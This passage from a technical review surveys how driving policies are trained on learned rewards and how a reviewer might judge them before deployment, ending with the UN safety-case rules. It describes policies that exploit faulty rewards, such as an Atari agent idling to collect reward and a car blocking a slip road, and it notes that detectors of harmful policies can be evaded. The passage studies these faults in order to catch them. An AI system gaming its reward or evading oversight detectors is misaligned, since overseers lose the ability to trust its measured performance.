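Generating drives this way is slow, and the user has to wait for each round. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) instead let a person drive inside the learned simulator for a few minutes, crashes included. Real users then compared pairs of short segments from these drives and gave a reason for each choice. The team again used Car Racing, along with a harder version that has potholes and other cars, and the images were similar to those in the earlier work.

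In the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, the label is 1 if the rater prefers the first segment and 0 if the rater prefers the second. Here, the label also depends on the reason for the preference. A preference for the first segment might get 1 if the second was unsafe, but only 0.75 if the first was merely better. With a label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the first score rises further above the second, whereas with a label of 0.75 it is lowest when the first score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

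Ordinary preference labels don't show how much a choice matters, and letting raters give safety reasons partly fixes this. In the earlier example, a rater who notices the half-hidden child can now say that the other plan was dangerous, and the label will count for more than one about a slightly jerky stop. Labels from raters who didn't notice the child are no better than before. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that safety reasons can make driving safer in the respects people named, but sometimes worsen performance or other aspects of safety.

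*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) corrects an existing reward using people's explanations of what made the driving bad. The method trains a policy for a while, then shows the user the policy's highest-scoring drives. The user marks a stretch of bad driving and says which feature or action made it bad. A network learns to predict how often users have marked a given stretch, and further training uses the original reward minus a penalty proportional to that prediction.

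Gajcin and colleagues report that their method corrected a faulty reward in three tasks: motorway driving, a small grid world and a stock-ordering problem. In the motorway task, the original reward ignored lane changes. A simulated user marked any stretch with more than two lane changes in five steps and gave the car's sideways position as the reason. The policy received lists of numbers rather than images and chose among discrete actions.

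The method gets many examples from one mark by copying the marked stretch of driving, keeping the feature the user named, and randomising the rest. This saves labelling, but it also trains the network to treat everything else as irrelevant, so a car that changes lane three times to get around debris receives the same penalty as one that weaves for no reason. The penalty also depends on the last few steps, so a critic whose input covers only the present moment can't predict it properly. An actor-critic learner would need recent positions as part of its input.

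### Finding scenes where a formula fails

Some errors are in the weights a reward gives its terms, and relabelling images won't fix them. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) wrote a program that searches for scenes in which a designer's weights are likely to fail. They tested it on a simplified merging task in which a car had to reach the leftmost lane among obstacles and vehicles moving at constant speed. The task didn't involve cameras, and the reward was a weighted sum of six hand-chosen features, such as progress and distance from obstacles.

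The program treats the designer's weights as a clue to the true ones:

P(designer's weights | true weights) ∝ e^(β × true return of the driving that the designer's weights produce)

This again assumes Boltzmann rationality, here in the person who writes the reward. Many different sets of weights lead to good driving in the scenes tested so far, and all of them are plausible. Suppose that squeezing past an obstacle gains 2 points for progress and loses one unit of clearance. Squeezing past is then worth +1 if clearance has a weight of 1, and −3 if it has a weight of 5. The two rewards produce identical driving on an empty road, so testing there can't distinguish them.

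The program proposes the scene predicted to narrow down the true weights the most, which in this example would have an obstacle near the car's path. The designer adjusts the weights until the car drives well there too, and the program proposes another scene. In experiments with simulated designers and with robotics experts, He and Dragan found that this method exposed harder scenes and improved the reward in fewer rounds.

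The same search could help a team that adds up learned sub-scores, as Jiang and colleagues did. The search assumes that some set of weights produces good driving everywhere and that the scenes available during development cover those on the road. If no weights produce good driving in a proposed scene, the reward is missing a feature, and the designer has to add one.

### Two hundred pairs about braking

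Suppose a team fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to 5,000 pairs of clips in which no car brakes harder than 3 m/s². The policy trained with this model approaches red lights at full speed and brakes at 7 m/s². The clips provide no evidence about such hard stops, but the reward model scores them 0.3 above gentle ones because the car covers more road before it stops.

The team collects 200 new pairs from the policy's approaches to red lights. Each pair has one gentle stop and one late stop, and raters prefer the gentle stop in 90 per cent of pairs. The team uses 150 pairs for fitting and keeps 50 for testing. For the new pairs to make up a fifth of each training batch, the program has to draw each one about eight times as often as an old pair.

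Before the repair, the model predicted that people would choose the gentle stop 43 per cent of the time. The best fit to the new labels makes the gentle stop's reward higher than the alternative's by ln 9, or about 2.2, which raises the predicted share to 90 per cent. Accuracy on the 50 test pairs rises from 10 to 90 per cent, and the policy now gets more reward for braking earlier.

The new pairs all show red lights, so they fit "late braking at a red light is bad" and "hard braking is bad" equally well. If the network learns the second, broader rule, as it may well do, refitting lowers the score of every hard stop by 2.5, including a stop for a child who runs into the road. The table shows the better plan's score minus the worse plan's, so a negative number means that the model ranks them in the wrong order.

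| Choice | Before | After the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle stop instead of a late, hard one at a red light | −0.3 | 2.2 |
| Emergency stop instead of narrowly missing a child | 2.0 | −0.5 |

The old model ranked the emergency correctly because it had learned from its original training clips to penalize passing close to people, and had not learned to penalize hard braking. After the repair, it scores the near miss higher than braking hard. The 50 test pairs and the original held-out clips would not reveal this error because they contain no emergencies.

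The remedy is to label contrasting cases together. The team could add 50 pairs in which hard braking is right and reserve other emergencies for the retest. This works only if the network can distinguish the two situations. If glare hides the child, the network has to fit the same reward gap to both groups. People prefer the gentler plan in 135 of the 200 pairs now used for fitting, so the best single gap is 0.7 in that plan's favour, and the model still ranks the plans wrongly in the emergency. In that case, the team needs a better camera or a different network.

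### Learning from takeovers

When a safety driver takes control, the recording contains both the policy's mistake and the driver's correction. Recent methods mostly use such recordings to change the policy directly.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used takeovers to correct a driving policy that takes a front-camera image, writes a short description of what to do, and then plans a path. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's exact state took over for two and a half seconds if the policy failed to slow down behind another car, was within a second of colliding, or got stuck in traffic. The policy then trained on these corrections, mixed with four times as many samples from its original data to keep its normal driving from getting worse.

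Because the mistake comes before the takeover, Gao and colleagues also labelled the second before each takeover. They had no corrected steering for that second, so they supplied only a sentence, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision, and relied on the policy's training to turn the words into braking. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning in reconstructions of the takeover scenes, using a hand-written reward that penalised collisions and distance from the program's path.

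On Bench2Drive, the resulting policy had a driving score of 89.7, 4.9 points higher than the policy it started from, and its average time to collision was 12 per cent longer. The specification error in the program that took over remains. If the program yields too late, the policy learns to do the same, and the reward penalises any better path for differing from the program's.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, try to get more training data from each takeover by a human supervisor. They show the supervisor the path the car is about to follow. If the supervisor steps in, the method records that the human's action was better than the policy's, both at the current position and at each of the next L predicted positions. The policy learns from these preferences and by imitating the human's actions.

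A small L covers few of the dangerous positions, but a large L attaches the human's action to positions where the human would have done something else. For example, steering left may be the right way to avoid a cone now but wrong a second later, when the car would be level with the kerb. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the policy can perform than the human, with one term for the problem caused by a small L and another for the problem caused by a large L. In simulated driving, their method needed less help from supervisors than an earlier method that also learned from takeovers.

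Neither method corrects the reward model. If a team repairs its policy this way and then resumes training on the old reward model, that model will still reward the same mistake. The team can avoid this by also using each takeover to refit the reward model, with the policy's plan and the driver's correction as a preference pair.

### Rules where a simulator can compute them

A team training in simulation can replace a learned collision score, such as *DriveReward*'s, with the simulator's collision check, since there is little reason to predict a quantity that a program can measure. The team can keep a learned model for judgements that no rule captures, as in the reward that combined exact PDMS with learned scores for legality and commands.

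Rule-based rewards still have specification errors, such as those in NAVSIM's lane-keeping and comfort scores. On real footage, a network has to detect the other cars before a rule can check for collisions, which reintroduces estimation error.

### Preferences without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs and leaves out both the reward model and the critic. If A is the preferred plan and B the rejected one, then

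loss = −ln σ(β [ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B))])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). This is the Bradley-Terry loss with a change in the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward. With β = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the policy is identical to the reference policy. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, the loss falls to 0.22.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, applied this to a policy that uses cameras and a laser scanner and chooses from a fixed set of paths. They worried about plans that look human but aren't safe. A path 30 centimetres from the human one may clip a parked car, and ordinary imitation hardly penalises the difference. It also treats stopping a metre too early the same as stopping a metre too late. So for each scene they took the path that best combined safety and human likeness, and paired it with one that was close to the human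 path but had a low PDMS.

The policy scored 90.0 on PDMS, 1.9 points more than the best imitation-trained policy in the comparison. Since PDMS also supplied the training pairs, this result can't be used to find faults in PDMS. Shang and colleagues removed the estimation error of a reward model but kept all the specification error of the rules. With human preferences instead, the policy would learn the raters' mistakes directly. The team would also be unable to test a reward model before it affected any driving. DPO on four-second plans doesn't account for consequences beyond four seconds.

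### Copying a teacher that sees everything

Another approach is to train a *teacher* by reinforcement learning on exact simulator state, then train a camera-based policy to copy its driving. The teacher needs no rendered images, so it can practise for billions of steps with little compute, and rules can compute its reward without estimation error.

Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026) trained such a teacher with PPO in *OPTED*. They rewarded it for making progress along the route while in lane and for reaching goals, and penalized it for collisions and leaving the road. The camera policies, called students, then drove through reconstructions of real streets. The teacher drove on from every position a student reached, and the student was trained to match the teacher's path, so it learned to recover from its own mistakes.

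The table shows the average scene score for two students. A scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays too far from the recorded route. Otherwise, it gets full marks if the car completes at least 80 per cent of that route.

| Further training | LTFv6 | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| Imitating recorded drivers | 12.8 | 25.2 |
| Learning to return to the recorded path | 32.9 | 30.7 |
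| Copying the teacher | 41.8 | 37.1 |

The teacher scored 64.8. Copying it was clearly the best of these options, but even the better student had a collision or left the road about every 430 metres. In a separate experiment without cameras, copying reached 95 per cent of the teacher's score after 6,800 practice drives, compared with 6.2 million for training the student directly with reinforcement learning.

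The teacher's reward still shaped the result. An earlier version rewarded the car only for reaching its goal, which favoured fast driving, and the car's changes in acceleration were far from those of human drivers. Teachers based on an older design had higher scene scores than the new one (over 97 compared with 93), but their students drove less smoothly and covered less distance between infractions, so scene score was a poor basis for choosing a teacher. The final reward has no term for comfort and no direct penalty for running a red light.

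*DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained its teacher on a reward that multiplies six scores for safety, compliance and comfort, with separate penalties for serious failures. The student uses four cameras and learned from the teacher's paths on recorded scenes, without driving in a simulator itself. Replacing human paths with the teacher's lowered the student's PDMS slightly, from 93.9 to 93.6. The score rose to 94.4 when the team also had the teacher drive from the same scenes to destinations not covered by the recordings.

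A larger version of the student, trained on additional simulated scenes, scored 95.3, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. It beat them only on progress (92.5 to 87.5) and did slightly worse on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. The comparison slightly disadvantages the student, because the replayed traffic had reacted to the human's driving, not the student's. Still, if some of the humans' slowness was sensible caution, as Song and colleagues found, part of the student's advantage is specification error.

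*DriveZero* also still uses learned scores. The student proposes 64 paths, and a network trained to predict the components of PDMS chooses among them. That network can misread an image, as a reward model can, but it doesn't supply the target for the paths. On a harder benchmark, the teacher's extended-comfort score was only 18 out of 100 in the first stage and 11 in the second, even though its reward included comfort.

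A teacher with access to the exact state can also react to things that no camera shows. Suppose 100 scenes look the same to the student, but in ten of them a pedestrian is hidden behind a van. The teacher stops in those ten and drives on in the other ninety. Da Col and colleagues train their camera students to minimise the absolute distance from the teacher's path, and the single path that does this best across all 100 scenes is to drive on. A cautious human would slow down in every scene, but the teacher never demonstrates this because its input always includes whether a pedestrian is there. They mention limiting the teacher to what the student can perceive as one remedy.

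## Deciding whether the policy may be deployed

Before a repaired policy drives on public roads, a reviewer has to accept or refuse it. The reviewer will probably receive dozens of scores and should first find out where each one came from. The reward model's score doesn't count in the policy's favour, because the policy was trained to raise it. New labels from the same rule, or from the same raters with the same instructions, can expose estimation error but will repeat any specification error.

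If a team trains a policy on a learned copy of PDMS and reports that the simulator's exact PDMS is 95 out of 100, the reviewer can conclude that the policy didn't merely exploit errors in the copy. But a high PDMS is weak evidence of comfort or of what happens after the first four seconds. Better evidence would be accelerations measured over whole drives, collisions counted to the end of each route, and ratings from passengers who labelled none of the training data.

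Choosing these measures takes judgement too. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists passengers, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake in how a car drives, and reports finding no research on how to measure whether a reward reflects their interests. A reviewer who sees only the average motorway speed, for example, might accept the policy that blocks the slip road. It makes sense to choose several measures, and the worst acceptable value of each, before seeing any results.

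### What each kind of test can show

Take the earlier example of the policy that learns to tailgate white lorries.

*Open-loop scores* compare the policy's plans with a recording. They may show that the policy would have closed the gap to a white lorry in the recording. But white lorries appear only as often as the human driver met them, perhaps in 1 per cent of the footage, so the average score hardly changes. The scores also can't show whether the policy seeks out white lorries. Xu and colleagues list the mismatch between offline measures and actual driving performance among the problems that often make training unreliable.

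In *closed-loop simulation* the policy controls the car, so the share of its time spent behind white lorries can rise from 1 to 60 per cent, and anyone who logs following distances will notice. But the fault may never appear if all the simulator's lorries are grey.

In *shadow driving*, the policy runs on live camera images in a real car while a human drives, and engineers record what the policy would have done. Suppose the human brakes for 1,000 red lights, and in 40 cases the policy would still have been accelerating. Those 40 cases are good evidence of a fault on real images, but they don't show whether the policy would have stopped in time, because the human's braking slows the car and changes what the camera records next.

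*Supervised road tests* have real consequences, but the safety driver prevents many of them. If a car covers 6,000 km with 12 takeovers and no collisions, the driver may have prevented some collisions that the policy would have caused. Engineers can reconstruct the 12 takeovers in a simulator and let the policy continue without the driver. If three of them end in a collision, the estimated collision rate without a driver is one per 2,000 km. Even if the reconstructions are accurate, the 95 per cent upper limit on that rate is about one per 770 km.

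### What 3,000 clean scenarios prove

If a policy has a probability p of colliding in each scenario, the chance that it completes n independent scenarios without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 scenarios and no collisions, the limit is 0.1 per cent per scenario. One collision would raise it to 0.16 per cent and two to 0.21 per cent.

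The limit applies only to the mix of scenarios in the test. A policy that passes 3,000 scenarios in dry weather may still fail in rain.

The scenarios also have to be independent. Suppose a team takes 30 junctions and creates 100 versions of each by changing the colours of the cars. If the policy handles every version of a junction the same way, the test amounts to 30 scenarios, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent.

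Choosing the policy with the best test result can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose a team tests 20 policies on separate sets of 3,000 scenarios, and each policy has a true collision rate of 0.1 per cent of scenarios. Each policy has a 5 per cent chance of finishing its test without a collision, so the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. The reviewer should therefore ask how many policies the team tested, and have the submitted one tested again on new scenarios.

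A flawless test result is weak evidence that a policy handles rare events safely. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in 1 of every 10,000 scenarios, and the policy hits the child every time. A random sample of 3,000 scenarios has a 74 per cent chance of including no such child, so this policy would usually pass. Reward models are likely to be least reliable in these rare situations.

Test driving is a slow way to show that a policy rarely causes collisions. To show that a policy has fewer than one collision per 500,000 km, a team needs about 1.5 million km of driving without a collision, which would take ten test cars 500 days at 300 km a day each. If the team retrains the policy halfway through, the kilometres already driven are evidence only about the old policy.

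Engineers can instead stage the rare event. If the policy avoids the child in 300 independent staged scenarios, the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 1 per cent. Multiplying that limit by the event's frequency of 1 in 10,000 gives at most one such collision per million scenarios. The calculation depends on a reliable estimate of the frequency and on staged children who behave like real ones. It also covers only the dangers that engineers thought to stage.

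### Many rewards that fit the same labels

Test drives show what the policy does, but the reviewer may still be unsure how to value it. Many different reward functions fit the same labels about equally well, and the trained reward model is only one of them. Engineers can evaluate the finished policy under a large number of them:

1. Draw thousands of reward functions, choosing those that fit the labels better more often.
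2. Calculate the policy's return under each one.
3. Report a low quantile, such as the return that the policy exceeds under 95 per cent of the draws.

The distribution of rewards in the first step is the *posterior*. Engineers can also report a high quantile of the policy's *regret*, which is how much lower its return is than that of the best policy for each reward. This method doesn't require knowing the reward model's largest error, unlike the worst-case bound 2ε/(1−γ).

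Suppose the reward is progress minus a penalty for each close pass, and the labels leave the size of the penalty uncertain. On each drive, a bold policy earns 10 points for progress and makes one close pass, while a cautious policy earns 7 and makes none.

| Penalty per close pass | Share of draws | Bold policy's return | Cautious policy's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 30% | 8 | 7 |
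| 12 | 10% | −2 | 7 |

The bold policy has a higher average return than the cautious one, 7.6 against 7. But the 5 per cent quantile of its return is −2, while the cautious policy's is 7. If these were the only two policies available, the 95 per cent quantile of regret would be 9 for the bold policy and 2 for the cautious one. A reviewer who worries about the large penalty would choose the cautious policy.

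Suppose the cautious policy avoids close passes by stopping on pedestrian crossings three times per drive. The true reward deducts 4 points each time, so the policy's true return is 7 − 12 = −5. None of the sampled rewards has a term for blocking a crossing, so the policy still gets 7 in every draw and the bound looks certain. Drawing more rewards wouldn't change this. The method only covers uncertainty among rewards that the model can represent, so it fails when the true reward isn't one of them.

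Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the regret version in a simple driving simulation. The car travelled faster than the traffic on a three-lane motorway, and at each step it could move left, move right or stay in lane. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, five for the car's position across the road and one for a collision. Brown and Niekum sampled weights that fitted a single collision-free demonstration of 100 steps, assuming that the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational. They calculated an upper bound on the 95th percentile of regret for three policies. The last column gives a simpler bound, based on the largest difference between how often each feature occurred under the policy and in the demonstration.

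| Policy | Collisions | Bound from sampled rewards | Simpler bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids other cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars and changes lanes at random | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The sampled rewards ranked the policies correctly. The simpler bound ranked the safe policy last because that policy kept to the right, whereas the demonstrator had used all the lanes.

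However, the policy that ignored other cars came out only 0.24 worse than the safe one, in a task where regret could reach 10. Such a bound could help a reviewer choose between policies, but setting a limit for acceptance would be hard. The simulation did not use cameras or continuous steering. It also had no true reward to check the bounds against, so it tested only the ranking of policies.

Brown and Niekum knew the true reward in 200 random grid worlds, and the true regret there stayed below the bound about 98 per cent of the time. When the demonstrator took a random action 20 per cent of the time but their model assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, the bound was often too low. A wrong model of the human can therefore invalidate the bound, just as a missing feature can.

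This version of the method is slow because it has to find the best policy for every sampled reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided this step and worked from images. They first trained a network on ranked clips of Atari games, then froze everything except its last layer and sampled only that layer's weights. The Bradley-Terry model gave the probability of the rankings under each set of weights. Every sampled reward is a weighted sum of the same features, so the team could score a policy under all of them by running it, adding up the features it collected, and multiplying the totals by each set of weights. They drew 100,000 rewards on a laptop in about five minutes, which is enough to estimate a 5 per cent quantile, while an ensemble of five reward models is far too small.

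In the shooting game Beam Rider, the method exposed a policy that exploited the reward by doing nothing and surviving until the emulator's time limit. Its real score was 0, but its average return under the sampled rewards was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary policies. A reviewer who saw only the averages would have picked it, but its 5 per cent quantile was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best ordinary policy.

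The method was less reliable in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. A policy that never released the ball had a 5 per cent quantile of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of the weakest ordinary policy. The best policy scored 401 points in the real game but had a quantile of −370, probably because the best of the ranked clips scored only 32 points and showed no comparable play. When the team added one correctly ranked clip from each of these two policies, the quantiles changed to −13.5 for the policy that never released the ball and 289 for the best one.

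A very low quantile can mean either that the policy drives badly or that nobody has labelled driving like it, so the reviewer should ask for labels on the policy's own drives before rejecting it. The frozen layers also limit which reward functions the method can sample. If their features don't distinguish a red traffic light from a green one, no set of weights can penalise running a red light.

### Comparing the policy with a trusted one

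A reviewer may already have a policy that people have watched and judged acceptable. Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could detect harmful policies by comparing them with a trusted one, without using the true reward. In the traffic tasks, the unknown policy drove, and at every tenth step the program measured the difference between the two policies' action probabilities in the same state. It then took either the average or the range of these differences over the drive.

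The table shows results for three detectors on five tasks. Each percentage is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are measures of how much two probability distributions differ.

| Task and fault in the reward | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
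|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging, average speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic response, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one task, and nobody would know in advance which detector suits a new fault. In the third row, the task in which large networks learned to block the slip road, both averages were barely better than guessing. The figures are also imprecise, because each task had between 10 and 23 policies. One of the researchers labelled these policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases.

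A detector of this kind measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, and a policy that drives better also differs. A high score is a good reason to watch the drives in which the two policies disagree most, but a low score isn't a reason to accept the policy. Pan and colleagues also warn that if engineers train a policy against a detector, the detector has to withstand deliberate evasion. A team that has used the detector's score in training should give the reviewer other evidence.

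### Filters that override the policy

A *run-time safety filter* can reduce the harm from many reward faults by checking each planned path just before the car follows it. If the path breaks a rule, such as keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles, the filter substitutes braking or another path. The filter doesn't change the policy's learned preferences, so a policy that learned to tailgate white lorries will keep generating paths that follow them too closely.

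The protection a safety filter provides depends on how often the policy proposes dangerous plans. Suppose the filter misses 1 per cent of them. If the policy proposes two per 100 km, one gets through every 5,000 km on average, but if a reward fault raises the rate to 50 per 100 km, one gets through every 200 km. The filter's misses may also coincide with the policy's own mistakes. For example, if both rely on the front camera, glare that hides a cyclist from the policy also hides the cyclist from the filter.

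A filter can enforce only the rules that engineers give it. The policy that blocks the slip road would pass every collision check.

If the filter is on during training and the reward model scores the path the car actually followed, a dangerous proposal earns the reward of the safe path that replaced it. Training then doesn't discourage such proposals. The reviewer should ask for simulated results with the filter on and off, and for the number of interventions per 100 km. If that number rises after retraining, the policy has probably got worse, even if collisions haven't increased.

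### What a safety case needs to say about the reward

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, 2026). They are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the two texts contain the same rules but belong to different international agreements. Countries under the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, under which the United States, Canada and China voted, has no such arrangement. The secretary of the responsible working party expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, but WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about a month after adoption. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says Canada has to pass its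 own regulations before the rules bind anyone there.

The rules require a *safety case* and set no single performance figure. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN session in March, Japan's representative said the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Manufacturers therefore have considerable freedom to choose their evidence, which gives a reviewer more reason to ask whether any of it depends on the reward model.

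Bennett Jones reports that a driving system has to match or exceed the safety of a careful, competent human driver, and that it may not change itself through learning while it drives. Both requirements matter particularly for reinforcement learning. A manufacturer can still retrain the policy away from the road, but the new version needs its own evidence. Guidance on what evidence to supply was still in draft this year, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists a revised version for discussion in September.

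The UN requirements in the last column apply to the whole driving system. The first two columns suggest what each requirement would mean for a policy trained on a learned reward.

| Evidence about the reward | Reason to refuse the policy | UN requirement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, arrivals and harsh braking over whole drives, from sources that played no part in the reward | All the favourable scores come from the reward model or its labelling rule | At least as safe as a competent and careful human driver |
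| A list of what the reward omits or gets wrong, with a separate test for each item | A known fault appears in the policy's drives and nothing limits it | No unreasonable risk |
| The number of independent scenarios, the 95 per cent limits, and the number of policies the team tested | The limits are looser than the safety claim, or the team reports only its best policy | Validation by simulation, track tests and road trials |
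| A comparison of the same drives on the road and in the simulator | The policy behaves differently in the two | Credible test environments, including virtual ones |
| A low quantile of return under many plausible rewards, with a list of the features those rewards can use | The quantile is low and nobody has labelled the drives responsible, or an important feature is missing | No unreasonable risk |
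| Results with the run-time filter on and off, and the rate of interventions | The policy is acceptable only because the filter intervenes constantly | Robust design |
| A record of which labels, reward model and policy weights belong to each test | The tests used an earlier version | Audited safety management over the system's whole life |
| A plan to record following distances, interventions and complaints, with a named person who can withdraw the policy | Nobody would notice if the policy began to exploit the reward in a new city | Monitoring, reporting and data storage after deployment |
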